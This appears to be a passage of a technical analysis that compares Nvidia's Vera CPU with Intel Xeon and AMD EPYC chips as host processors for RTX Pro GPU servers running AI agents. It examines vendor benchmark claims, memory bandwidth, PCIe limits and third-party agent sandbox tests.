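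Nvidia also claims that Vera's memory uses much less power. Its figures are under 30 watts in one account, under 40 in another, and 30–40 watts for a full set of modules in the white paper. It compares these with well over 100 watts for ordinary DDR5 server memory and more than 200 for MRDIMMs, a faster type of DDR5 module.

If all these figures are per CPU, a server with two Veras would save at least 120 watts compared with DDR5. That is a little over 2% of the 5,500 watts that the processors and graphics cards in Giga Computing's machine can use. Compared with MRDIMMs, the saving would be about 6%. Low-power memory saves a much larger share of the power in Nvidia's CPU racks, which have no GPUs.

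### HPE's argument about bottlenecks

John Carter of HPE told Burke in June that a traditional x86 processor is like a two-lane highway in a traffic jam. In his view, Vera adds lanes, whereas raising the speed limit from 40 to 80 would do nothing for cars that aren't moving.

HPE has its own interest in promoting Vera, and Carter was explaining the company's ProLiant DL394 server, but Carter's argument differs from Nvidia's. Nvidia emphasizes the speed of each core, while Carter said the improvement was "less about speed" and more about how the processor handles memory. Which advantage matters depends on the program. A compiler that works mostly from cache would benefit from a fast core, whereas a database that scans large tables would benefit from higher memory bandwidth.

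Carter also praised Vera for removing the complications of NUMA, or non-uniform memory access. In a NUMA system, some memory is closer to a given core than the rest, and programs run faster if software keeps their data nearby. Nvidia says large two-processor x86 servers can have as many as 32 memory zones. A single Vera has one zone, but a server with two Veras has two, so software there still has to account for NUMA, though with fewer zones. Administrators who have already tuned their x86 servers for NUMA would gain less from this than those who haven't.

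Carter also suggested that earlier Arm servers failed because their makers tried to compete across the whole market, whereas Nvidia "stayed super specific" about the work it wanted. He named agents and programs limited by memory or bandwidth. Chris Marriott, an Nvidia vice president, agreed and said the company did not plan to make dozens of Vera models extending down to basic servers.

This is a sensible way to introduce a new processor, but it does not fit well with the broad claims Nvidia made for the RTX Pro line in 2025. If Vera suits only some of that work, customers who run many kinds of programs have less reason to choose it as their host CPU. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* also concludes that Nvidia prioritized per-core speed over total throughput.

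### What carries over to the RTX Pro servers

Nvidia developed Vera together with its Rubin GPUs, and some of Vera's advantages depend on how the two connect. The NVLink-C2C link in the Vera Rubin racks is fast and coherent, meaning that the hardware keeps the CPU's and GPUs' views of shared memory consistent. A GPU can work directly on data in the CPU's memory without the program having to manage separate copies.

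RTX Pro cards use PCIe rather than NVLink-C2C, which Nvidia's white paper presents as a way to avoid the software overhead of accelerators on PCIe. The new servers therefore keep overhead that Nvidia designed Vera Rubin to reduce.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Vera RTX Pro | RTX Pro with Intel or AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-to-GPU link | NVLink-C2C, 900 GB/s each way, shared by two GPUs | PCIe 5.0, about 64 GB/s each way per GPU | PCIe 5.0, about 64 GB/s each way per GPU |
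| Coherent memory across CPU and GPU | Yes | No | No |
| Peak memory bandwidth per CPU | 1.2 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | About 0.5–0.6 TB/s in the GIGABYTE and ASUS servers |

The lack of this link would slow the server most when a model is too big for the GPUs' memory. If a model exceeds one card's memory by 32 GB, and the software has to bring in the excess from system memory at every step, PCIe 5.0 would add half a second to each step. Half the bandwidth of a Vera Rubin link would add about 0.07 seconds. Vera's fast memory cannot make up for this, because even ordinary server memory is several times as fast as one card's PCIe link.

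Vera supports PCIe 6, which is twice as fast per lane as PCIe 5.0, and has 88 lanes in a CPU-only configuration. The extra speed can help network cards and storage. It could also help several GPUs that share a switch to the CPU, but it does not make an individual PCIe 5.0 card faster.

Giga Computing advertises confidential computing, a security feature that protects data while programs are using it. Vera Rubin extends that protection over the coherent link to the GPUs without extra copies of the data, but a PCIe card cannot use that link.

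Nvidia does not treat the coherent link as essential. In March, it listed servers with PCIe GPUs among the uses of one- and two-processor Vera systems. It also offers HGX Rubin NVL8, a platform in which Vera connects over PCIe even to Rubin GPUs.

The RTX Pro servers keep Vera's cores, fabric and memory, and the fast link between two Veras. So the case for a faster CPU in the 10-second example still holds, because most tool results are small enough for PCIe. But these servers have less use for some of Vera's design. According to xpu.pub, Vera needs so much on-chip bandwidth partly to move data between memory and a GPU on NVLink, which it won't do in these servers.

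Air cooling may also reduce Vera's speed. Nvidia lets manufacturers set the chip's power limit between 250 and 450 watts. Supermicro's air-cooled server allows 350, while the chip tested by the review site Phoronix was rated at 450, according to Nvidia. xpu.pub expects clock speed to vary roughly in proportion to the limit, which would make the air-cooled chip about a fifth slower. The loss may well be smaller, since a chip's power use generally rises faster than its clock speed. Until manufacturers publish results for finished servers, buyers cannot be sure that the machines will match tests run at 450 watts.

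xpu.pub has a broader reservation about Vera's memory. It considers the LPDDR5X design less suitable for companies' own data centers, which is where most RTX Pro servers are supposed to go.

The division of work in Nvidia's launch materials needs no coherent link between CPU and GPU. In the wording Martin quotes, Vera handles "agentic application execution, orchestration and data movement", and the GPUs accelerate graphics and heavy computation. The headline claim of a speedup of up to 200 times applies to programs that use CUDA-X, Nvidia's libraries for moving such work from the CPU to the GPU, and these libraries also work with Intel and AMD CPUs.

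A faster CPU matters less as more work moves to the GPUs. If 3 of the 4 CPU seconds in the example are spent on data analysis that the GPUs can do in 0.1 seconds, the task falls from 10 seconds to 7.1 with the old CPU. A CPU 1.5 times as fast would then save only another third of a second, or about 5%.

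## The case for staying with Intel and AMD

AMD agrees with Nvidia that agents need strong CPUs but disagrees about which kind. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026), a blog post from June, argues that agents depend on much more software than the tools they run, including databases, web services, caches and the middleware that coordinates their work. The load on these services grows with the number of agents, so a company with thousands of agents needs a great deal of CPU capacity, which it has to fit within limited power and floor space. AMD therefore compares processors by throughput, the total work they complete with all their cores busy.

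By that measure AMD claims a large lead. It estimates that a rack of its 192-core EPYC 9965 processors does 2.37 times the work of a rack of Veras on the same power. It projected a figure of 3.30 times for the 256-core successor, code-named Venice. The EPYC 9965 was already on sale in June, fits standard liquid-cooled racks and runs the x86 software companies already have.

### How AMD calculated its lead

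According to its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026), AMD calculated each rack's performance by multiplying a two-processor server's performance on six benchmarks by the estimated number of such servers that a 100 kW supply can run. It assumed that an EPYC 9965 server uses 1.18 times the power of a Vera server, so a rack holds 0.85 times as many, and that a Venice server uses 1.41 times the power, so a rack holds 0.71 times as many. Both racks get the same supply, so the 2.37 ratio is an estimate of relative work per watt and would be about the same for a much smaller rack.

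These are AMD's estimates per rack, with Vera as 1:

| Workload | Xeon 6980P (128 cores) | EPYC 9965 (192 cores) | Venice (256 cores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General computing (SPECrate 2017, integer) | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Business software in Java | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 |
| Web server (NGINX) | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Key-value store (Redis) | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| In-memory cache (Memcached) | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
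| Database transactions (TPROC-C) | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 |
| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 |

AMD did not have a Vera to test, so it took its own published results for Nvidia's Grace Superchip, which joins two Grace processors, and multiplied them all by 1.63. That factor comes from Phoronix, which in May found Vera 63% faster than Grace on average across a different and more varied set of programs.

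Another result from Phoronix casts doubt on this step. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Vera CPU With 88 Olympus "Arm" Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* that Phoronix found Vera 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P. AMD's model puts the Xeon ahead of Vera by 46% per rack, or 72% per server. Both results can be right only if the two sets of programs behave very differently. In that case, there is little reason to expect a 1.63-fold gain for Vera over Grace on AMD's six benchmarks.

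However, the factor of 1.63 between Grace and Vera would have to be badly wrong to erase AMD's lead. Vera would have to be about 3.9 times as fast as Grace to match the EPYC 9965. It has 1.22 times as many cores as Grace, and Nvidia claims that each core executes up to 1.5 times as many instructions per cycle. At equal clock speeds, those figures would make Vera up to 1.83 times as fast as Grace and reduce AMD's lead from a factor of 2.37 to 2.11. Vera's second thread per core could reduce it further. Intel's lead is less secure because Vera would need to be only 2.4 times as fast as Grace to match the Xeon.

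#### The Venice projection

The Venice figure depends on a further estimate, that a Venice server does about 1.7 times the work of an EPYC 9965 server. AMD's published ratios roughly reproduce its result:

- one EPYC 9965 server: 2.37 ÷ 0.85 = 2.79 times a Vera server
- one Venice server: 2.79 × 1.7 = 4.74 times a Vera server
- a rack of Venice servers: 4.74 × 0.71 = 3.37 times a rack of Vera servers

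The result is 2% above AMD's 3.30, a gap that rounding in the 1.7 can explain. The projection adds no new evidence about Vera. If AMD underestimated Vera, both the 2.37 and the 3.30 are too high by the same proportion.

Only the benchmark results for Grace, the EPYC 9965 and the Xeon are measurements. AMD estimated the performance of Vera and Venice and the power use of every server. AMD itself calls the results a "directional comparison rather than direct measured rack benchmarks".

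Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* objects that a rack's performance does not grow in proportion to the number of servers, because network connections, heat and power limit it. This objection is fair for one large database spread over many machines, but it matters less for web servers and caches, which work mostly independently.

#### AMD's later figures

AMD's measurements in July suggest that 1.7 was too generous. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) tested single-processor systems on the CPU work around an AI model, including web requests, document search and databases. One test replayed commands from recorded agent sessions, such as searching code and compressing files, and added sessions until the machine reached its limit. Across all the stages, the EPYC 9965 did 82% more work than the Xeon 6980P, and the EPYC 9996, the 256-core Venice, did 174% more than the Xeon. The gain from one EPYC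 generation to the next is therefore a factor of about 1.5 (2.74 divided by 1.82). With that factor, the rack calculation gives Venice a lead over Vera of about 3.0. AMD did not include Vera in these tests.

In September AMD published a direct comparison. TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026) reports that the EPYC 9996 delivered 2.24 times the performance of a Vera system on SPECrate 2026, a newer version of the first benchmark in AMD's June table. AMD's June estimate for the older version works out to 3.38 times per server. The two versions use different programs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large. If both systems had the same number of processors and AMD's power estimates are right, Venice would deliver about 1.6 times Vera's performance per rack on this test, instead of 2.4 times.

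The September figure also implies that each of the 256 cores does only about 77% as much work as a Vera core. AMD's smaller chips have faster cores. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* reports AMD's claim that a 96-core Venice is 20% faster per core than Vera, up from the 11% AMD projected in June. Such a chip would do about 1.3 times the total work of a Vera. Buyers have to choose between AMD's highest throughput and its fastest cores.

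Nvidia does not seem to have disputed AMD's figures directly. *NVIDIA Vera CPU Is Architected For The Agentic AI Era* (Mujtaba, 2026), published six weeks after AMD's blog post, covers a July presentation in which Nvidia again stressed the speed of a single core. Nvidia also cites tests by the AI company Prime Intellect in which Vera's memory delays stayed low and steady as more jobs ran at once. AMD's totals do not measure these delays, which matter to a user waiting for one agent. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* notes that Nvidia restricted the tests Phoronix could run and that AMD chose its own numbers just as carefully.

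### Does the argument apply to a GPU server?

Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* (2026) notes that AMD's model describes racks of CPU servers that stand beside the GPU servers, and that all six benchmarks reward high core counts. Futurum, a research firm that works for many technology companies, still considers AMD's case strong for those racks.

Work per CPU watt matters less in an RTX Pro server. In Giga Computing's eight-GPU machine, the two host CPUs account for only about an eighth of the power that the processors and graphics cards can use. The server has two CPU sockets whichever chips the buyer chooses, so the important questions are how much work two chips can do and whether the agents have to wait for it.

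In the earlier example of ten tasks a second, the tools keep only 40 of two Veras' 176 cores busy, so AMD's extra cores would sit idle. If each tool instead kept eight cores busy for its 4 seconds, perhaps by running a much larger set of tests in parallel, the work would need 320 cores. The Veras would fall behind, while two EPYC 9965s, with 384 cores, could keep up if their cores were as fast as Vera's. A company that also ran its databases on the server would run out of cores sooner.

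But cooling may rule out AMD's largest chips. AMD rates the EPYC 9965 at 500 watts and tested the EPYC 9996 at 600, while GIGABYTE's Intel RTX Pro server allows 350 watts per CPU. If the air-cooled AMD servers have a similar limit, buyers will have to choose smaller or slower chips, and AMD's lead will shrink. Air cooling also limits Vera's power.

#### Counting agents

The chipmakers also advertise how many agents a rack can run, but they count them differently. Nvidia assumes one sandbox per core. AMD (2026), in its July announcement of the Venice range, counts one agent per thread, or two per core. Intel claims up to 150,000 agents for a rack of its Xeon 6+ processors. If that is the 36,864-core rack that Futurum describes, Intel assumes about four agents per core.

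Four agents per core is not absurd, given how lightly Zheng and colleagues' coding agents loaded the CPU. But these figures can't show how the processors rank, because they depend largely on the assumed number of agents per core.

Another weakness in AMD's claim of the most agents per watt is that AMD divides the threads of a 256-core Venice by 400 watts, though it ran its July tests of the EPYC 9996 at 600. At 400 watts, Venice has 3.3 times as many threads per watt as Vera, but at 600 watts it has only 2.2 times as many. AMD's claim of the most agents per dollar excludes Vera because, as AMD notes elsewhere, Nvidia has not published a price.

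### Venice as a host CPU

EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026) reports that AMD made its Venice chips generally available on 10 November, with servers already shipping. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC 'Venice' deep dive and benchmarking*, published the same day, found that two EPYC 9996s were up to 93% faster than the previous generation and that another Venice model, the 9686F, outclassed Vera. But Amir (2026) reports in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* that the full range will not ship until 2027.

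AMD's high-frequency models compete more directly with Vera in GPU servers. Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* describes host CPUs with 96 cores at up to 5 GHz, compared with 64 cores at that speed in the previous generation. They also support PCIe 6, but as with Vera, this would not speed up an RTX Pro 6000.

Memory bandwidth is one of Vera's main advantages over older x86 chips, but AMD's Venice is much more competitive. Tom's Hardware lists Venice at up to 1.6 TB/s per processor, compared with 1.2 TB/s for Vera. Venice needs the faster MRDIMM modules to reach that figure. With ordinary DDR5 modules, its 16 channels provide about 1 TB/s, slightly less than Vera.

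| Processor and memory | Peak bandwidth | Bandwidth per core |
|---|---|---|
| Vera, 88 cores, LPDDR5X | 1.2 TB/s | 13.6 GB/s |
| Venice, 96 cores, MRDIMM | 1.6 TB/s | 17 GB/s |
| Venice, 96 cores, ordinary DDR5 | 1.0 TB/s | 10.7 GB/s |
| Venice, 256 cores, MRDIMM | 1.6 TB/s | 6.4 GB/s |

A company that wants Vera's bandwidth per core on x86 can therefore get it, but it needs the right model, more expensive memory and a new server. GIGABYTE's AMD RTX Pro machine takes the older EPYC 9005, and Venice uses a different socket. Dell has built Venice into its PowerEdge R9825, which StorageReview describes as a 3U server with two of the chips.

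AMD also offers far more choice. Nvidia sells server makers a single 88-core Vera, whereas the smaller Venice platform alone will range from 8 to 128 cores. A company whose GPUs do nearly all the work could save money with a small host CPU, and one that runs many programs beside its agents could buy a large one. AMD (2026) adds in a white paper on Venice that server makers, operating systems and hypervisors have supported its x86 platform through five earlier generations. That record of support may matter more to a cautious buyer than the benchmark ratios.

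AMD is also adopting part of Vera's design. *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Verano, a host CPU for AI racks, will arrive in 2027. It uses the same low-power type of memory as Vera, which *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements* (Martin, 2026) describes as a first for EPYC. AMD intends Verano for large rack-scale systems, so it is unlikely to affect RTX Pro servers soon.

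### Intel as Nvidia's supplier and rival

The choice between Intel and AMD matters too. AMD's July tests included an AMD chip with the same number of cores as the Xeon 6980P, and Amazon's Graviton5, an Arm processor. The table shows three of the stages, with the Xeon as 1:

| Work | Graviton5 (192 cores) | EPYC 9755 (128 cores) | EPYC 9965 (192 cores) | EPYC 9996 (256 cores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
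| Running an AI data pipeline | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 3.42 |
| Searching for similar documents | 0.38 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 2.38 |
| Databases and key-value stores | 1.31 | 1.11 | 1.69 | 2.65 |

These are a competitor's tests, but they suggest that Intel's problem is more than a shortage of cores. Graviton5 also beat the Xeon in two of the three rows, so x86 does not guarantee higher throughput.

AMD did not test the Xeon 6+, Intel's strongest product for this kind of work. Futurum points out that it has 288 smaller, more efficient cores, and that a rack of these chips matches the 36,000 cores AMD promised for Venice. In October, Martin reported new racks with more than 46,000 Xeon cores. Intel's next server chip, the Xeon 7, will have up to 256 full-size cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*. Intel also plans faster memory support for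 some current Xeons in early 2027.

Intel's best argument in the RTX Pro dispute is that Nvidia keeps using Intel's CPUs. Nvidia chose a Xeon 6 as the host for its eight-GPU DGX B300 system in 2025, when its own Grace CPU was already on sale. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reported in October that Oracle is planning clusters of Rubin GPUs with two Xeon 6 processors as hosts. Oracle also rents out standalone Vera servers, so it evidently sees a use for both processors. Its cloud customers may want hosts that run their x86 software, though price or a shortage of Veras could also explain the plan.

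In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel agreed to build custom x86 CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems. They also planned to connect their chips through NVLink. An x86 host with NVLink could give customers the fast CPU-to-GPU connection that Nvidia has so far paired with its own Arm processors, while letting them keep their x86 programs.

The agreement also covers PC chips that combine Intel CPUs with Nvidia graphics. Liang (2026), in *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028*, expects the first in early 2028. TechSpot's *Intel CPUs with Nvidia RTX integrated graphics* traces that date to a journalist's report on Intel's internal roadmap, so it could easily change. Neither company appears to have named a product or a release date for the custom server CPUs, so a business choosing a server in 2027 cannot base its plans on them.

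### The x86 option remains

Nvidia is keeping the Intel and AMD versions of the RTX Pro servers, and Martin describes Vera as an additional option in the line. A customer who stays with x86 can still buy the same RTX Pro GPUs, and Nvidia still earns money from those sales.

This makes it easy to wait. A company with x86 RTX Pro servers can buy one Vera machine when they go on sale, run its own agents on both, and keep its other programs where they are.

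## Is Vera faster for this work?

Nvidia's headline claim is that its servers run CUDA-X tools at up to 200 times the speed of x86 servers without GPUs. These tools do their most intensive computation on GPUs, so most of the gain would appear with any host CPU, and the figure does not help show whether Vera is faster.

Suppose a simulation takes 200 seconds on an x86 server without GPUs and 1 second on a Vera RTX Pro server, where the GPUs work for 0.8 seconds and the CPU for 0.2. If an Intel CPU took one and a half times as long to do its part, an Intel server with the same GPUs would finish in 1.1 seconds. That server would be 182 times as fast as the one without GPUs, and Vera would account for a tenth of a second of the 199 seconds saved.

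Nvidia's 2025 claim for the Intel and AMD versions was up to 45 times. The increase to 200 doesn't measure Vera's contribution either, because the two claims may involve different programs or numbers of GPUs. As Martin noted, Nvidia has published no comparison with an Intel or AMD host using the same GPUs, so the evidence has to come from tests of Vera in other machines.

### The 1.8-times claim

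In a press release that TechPowerUp published, Giga Computing claims "1.8x faster agentic sandbox execution" for its eight-GPU server but gives no baseline. The number almost certainly comes from Nvidia, whose product page for the Vera CPU rack claims up to 1.8 times the speed of "leading x86 CPUs" for three jobs: compiling code, running chains of Python tools and analyzing software. The footnote identifies the rival chip only as a "latest generation x86 CPU". So 1.8 is a maximum for the Vera processor, and Giga Computing gives no sign of having measured it in its own server.

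*Nvidia launches Vera CPU for agents* (Davison, 2026) also broadens the claim to "1.8x faster task completion". Completing a task includes the model's work on the GPUs, which Vera does not speed up. In the earlier example of a 10-second task with 4 seconds of CPU work, running the tools 1.8 times as fast makes the whole task 1.22 times as fast.

### Phoronix's tests in May

The first results from outside Nvidia came from Phoronix, which tests hardware on Linux. It ran real programs and could compare the results with those of many other chips. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* reports that Nvidia invited Phoronix to its Santa Clara headquarters and chose the tests.

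Vera was 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P and, on average, 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F, which has 64 cores at up to 5 GHz. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a single very large win. Mujtaba notes that the tests did not cover performance per watt.

Vera's best-known result was in compiling the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system. Nvidia reports that one Vera finished in 20 seconds, the fastest time Phoronix had recorded in that test, and did twice as much work per core as a 128-core processor. That processor has 45% more cores than Vera, so it would have needed about 27 seconds. This is one of the more relevant results because coding agents often compile code.

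HotHardware adds that in some tests one Vera matched or beat servers with two x86 processors. A program that runs no faster on two processors than on one is probably not using all their cores. Such programs benefit from fast cores, and they include many of the tools that agents use.

### Speed per core and total throughput

In July, Nvidia published estimated results for SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of programs for comparing processors. The integer part includes compilers, code analysis and Python. Its SPECrate test measures throughput by running enough copies of each program at once to keep every core busy. ServeTheHome reports a score of 925 for two pre-production Veras and 898 for two of AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755s.

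Vera's lead is only 3%, although Nvidia's charts show it far ahead. The charts and the totals measure different things:

- Vera: 925 ÷ 176 cores = 5.3 points per core
- EPYC 9755: 898 ÷ 256 cores = 3.5 points per core

Each Vera core does about 1.5 times as much work, but the Vera server has only 0.69 times as many cores. Multiplying the two gives about 1.03 times as much work per server.

Vera helps a lot when an agent is waiting for one result, but hardly at all when a company has a long queue of work. Suppose a test run takes 60 seconds on a Vera core and therefore 90 seconds on an EPYC core. If agents start 100 test runs at once, both servers can give each run its own core, and the Vera server finishes 30 seconds sooner. If they start 1,760, some runs have to wait for a free core, and the Vera server needs 600 seconds to finish them all, compared with about 618 for the EPYC server.

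In practice the gap for 100 runs would be somewhat smaller, because a chip with many idle cores can run the busy ones at higher clock speeds.

#### The choice of rival and compiler

ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* argues that the EPYC 9755 was a convenient choice for comparison, because AMD didn't design it for the fastest cores or for a core count near Vera's. The 64-core EPYC 9575F is closer in purpose and scores 4.8–5.0 points per core in official results. Against that chip, Vera's lead per core is 6–10% instead of 50%. The 9575F, which dates from 2024, beats Vera on some of the individual programs.

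The compiler also affects the scores. Arm chipmakers usually build the benchmark with gcc, a free compiler that many developers use. AMD submits official results with its own compiler, which produces faster code for its chips. ServeTheHome found that Nvidia's figure for the EPYC 9755 was about 16% off the official one. Official EPYC 9755 systems score more than 1,000, which puts them ahead of Vera. In the example with 1,760 test runs, a score of 1,000 would cut the EPYC server's time to about 555 seconds.

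Both methods are reasonable. Agents that compile code today will mostly use gcc, so Nvidia's method fits their work. But a company that buys finished software gets whatever its supplier's compiler produced. SPEC reviews official results, and these also carry more weight in formal purchasing.

The table compares these scores with those of AMD's chips with more cores. Each system has two processors, and the total for the EPYC 9575F is calculated from its score per core.

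| Processor | Basis of the score | Cores | Total score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Nvidia's estimate | 176 | 925 | 5.3 |
| EPYC 9575F | Official | 128 | About 610–640 | 4.8–5.0 |
| EPYC 9755 | Nvidia's estimate | 256 | 898 | 3.5 |
| EPYC 9755 | Official | 256 | Over 1,000 | Over 3.9 |
| EPYC 9965 | Official | 384 | Over 1,200 | Over 3.1 |

Vera's total SPECrate score is about 45–50% higher than the EPYC 9575F's, but Phoronix found a lead of only 10% over the same chip. This is probably because SPECrate runs independent copies of a program, which can keep all of Vera's extra cores busy, while many of Phoronix's programs were single jobs that could not. A server running many separate sandboxes resembles the SPEC test, while a single large build or database query is closer to Phoronix's tests.

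#### Two readings of the same Venice score

Nvidia claims that Vera delivers up to 1.5 times the performance per core of AMD's new Venice chips on four programs from the SPEC suite that resemble agents' work, but it had not tested a Venice chip. It estimated Venice's results from an overall score of 2,070, assuming that the chip would have the same strengths and weaknesses across the individual programs as the previous EPYC generation, which Nvidia had tested. If AMD improved performance on some kinds of program more than others, the four estimates are wrong.

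The score of 2,070 also seems to explain AMD's September claim that its 256-core Venice is 2.24 times as fast as Vera, because 2,070 is 2.24 times Vera's score of 925. If both scores come from two-processor systems, the companies are using the same pair of numbers. AMD compares the total scores, while Nvidia compares the scores per core, and Vera's score per core is about 1.3 times Venice's over the whole suite.

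Both companies can therefore be right about the 256-core model. But Nvidia's comparison leaves out the 96-core Venice, which AMD claims has faster cores than Vera.

### Simulations and databases

Phoronix tested Vera again in October, using scientific programs. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) describes a comparison of a two-Vera system with pairs of EPYC 9575F, EPYC 9755 and Xeon 6980P chips. The programs included OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and the weather model WRF. This comparison was harder for Vera than the one in May because two of the three competing systems had 256 cores, while the Vera system had 176.

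Vera still performed better, and it did best in memory-intensive programs, according to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*, a German report on the same tests. That fits Vera's high memory bandwidth, which matters more to such programs than core count.

Nvidia reports an even larger gain from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where one Vera did more than three times the work of one x86 processor. The Vera system also had more than four times as much memory per core, so the result reflects the whole machine, not just the chip's speed. A CPU that is fast at simulation also may not help the buyer of an RTX Pro server, who would want to run as much of that work as possible on the GPUs.

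Database results are more relevant, since agents constantly look things up and many databases run on the CPU. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, collects several from early users. ClickHouse, which makes a database for analyzing large tables, ran its standard Arm program without tuning it for Vera. The program's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to all 176, and the system ranked first in ClickHouse's public hardware comparison. DuckLabs, which develops the DuckDB database, found that Vera had about 1.5 times the median performance of an Intel Xeon 6 on a standard set of analytical queries.

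Other partners report still larger gains. Nvidia cites three times the speed of leading x86 chips on large queries with Starburst and up to six times lower delays on live data streams with Redpanda. ServeTheHome calls Redpanda's tests "NVIDIA-blessed" and far from comprehensive. In those tests, Vera was slower than its x86 rivals when a few cores passed data to one another, and it was well ahead only by the time 64 cores took part. A sandbox that uses one to four cores would fall below the range where Vera was faster.

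Most of these database tests involve reading large amounts of data, which suits Vera's memory. They are not enough to judge how it handles many small transactions, such as orders in a web shop. AMD's rack estimates favor EPYC for such transactions, but AMD based them on results for Grace, not Vera.

Vera's results may still improve. According to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*, Nvidia said at a supercomputing conference in November that tuning software for Vera can raise performance by up to 39%. A laboratory that maintains its own simulation code can do this tuning itself, but a company that buys its database has to wait for the supplier. AMD's official SPEC scores show that x86 chips also gain from tuning.

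### Tests with agents

The most informative test for this dispute comes from DeepInfra, a cloud company that runs AI models and agents for its customers. *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents. Here's What We Measured* (2026) describes how the company recorded traffic from a live agent and replayed it on four kinds of processor. No model ran during the replay, so differences in a model's answers could not affect the result. The test used 20 cores on each processor, with one thread per core, and DeepInfra finalized its method before the Vera hardware arrived. DeepInfra isn't neutral, because it had early access to the chip and plans to use it, but some of its published numbers weaken Nvidia's case.

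The company measured how long each processor took to complete one step of coordinating an agent's work. It ran the test almost directly on the hardware and again inside microVMs, small virtual machines that isolate one customer's agent from another's.

| Processor | Step with little isolation | Vera's lead | Step in a microVM | Vera's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 29 ms | – | 58 ms | – |
| AMD EPYC 9005 | 35 ms | 1.2 times | 87 ms | 1.5 times |
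| Intel Xeon 6 (Granite Rapids) | 51 ms | 1.8 times | 103 ms | 1.8 times |
| Older Intel Xeon (Sapphire Rapids) | 64 ms | 2.2 times | 122 ms | 2.1 times |

Nvidia's figure of 1.8 fits the comparison with Intel's Xeon 6, but it overstates the lead over AMD. Coutand also misreports this test, writing in the Nvidia post that Vera reached up to 2.2 times the speed of "the best x86 processor". In DeepInfra's results, Vera had that lead over the slowest of the three x86 chips, and the fastest was AMD's.

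Running one thread per core probably helped Vera. ServeTheHome found that using a second thread raises the output of AMD's cores by 32–33%, while DeepInfra measured a gain of 20.5% for Vera under heavy load. If those gains applied here, and the amount of work completed rose in proportion to the speed of each step, Vera's lead over AMD would shrink from 1.2 times to about 1.1 without microVMs and from 1.5 to just under 1.4 with them.

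A CPU 1.2 times as fast as AMD's cuts the 10-second task to 9.3 seconds, and one 1.5 times as fast cuts it to 8.7. These savings are useful for someone waiting for an agent, but they are much smaller than a reader might expect from the 1.8 figure.

#### How many agents fit

DeepInfra also counted how many agents 20 cores could run while 99% of responses arrived within six seconds. Vera ran 256, or 12.8 per core. The x86 chips ran 160 each, which is 8 per core for AMD, although the Xeon 6 once reached 192.

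Vera's lead per core again shrinks to 10% for a whole processor. At those rates, an 88-core Vera would hold about 1,130 agents and a 128-core EPYC about 1,020. In practice, a full Vera stopped at a little over 574 because the software that starts the microVMs could not keep up. DeepInfra concluded that isolation limited performance more than the CPU did on every chip it tested. Isolation made typical work take 1.5 to 2 times as long, so a company might gain more by improving the isolation software than by changing processors.

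Server settings also affect speed. DeepInfra tuned a production machine with the same type of Xeon 6 to feed GPUs, limiting its clock speed to about 2.55 GHz. That machine was slower at agents' work than the standard version of the chip. An air-cooled Vera with a lower power limit could be slower for a similar reason.

DeepInfra's last demonstration used a setup similar to a small Vera RTX Pro server. A single Vera machine ran 256 isolated agents on some of its cores and a language model on others, while an RTX Pro 6000 card served another model. Each workload ran within about 2–4% of its speed when running alone. This is good evidence that the combination works, but DeepInfra did not repeat the demonstration on an x86 machine with the same card, so the results don't show what Vera adds over an x86 processor.

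#### Other evidence on agents

Other companies' results also favor Vera. Coutand reports that the AI search company Perplexity ran coding tasks 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on "traditional CPUs". Modal, which rents out sandboxes, got up to twice as much work per core from Vera as from comparable x86 hardware, and the advantage grew under heavy load. Daytona, another sandbox company, brought 1,000 sandboxes online in 10.8 seconds, compared with 88.4 on x86. That eightfold gain is too large for core speed alone to explain, so storage, networking or software probably contributed.

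Tom's Hardware, a reviewer with no plans to run agents on Vera, compared the chip with Intel's Xeon 6 and AMD's EPYC 9005 in *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, published on 30 October. Vera had the best Python results and the highest memory bandwidth. The Python results support Nvidia's case because many agents and their tools are written in Python. The site cautions that no standard benchmark yet measures the CPU's part in an agent's work from start to finish.

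### Speed and efficiency against different rivals

Nvidia has changed how it describes Vera. In July, it called the processor a "max single-threaded CPU at scale" (Ferreira, 2026, *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage*). By November, it was claiming both the fastest agents and the highest throughput.

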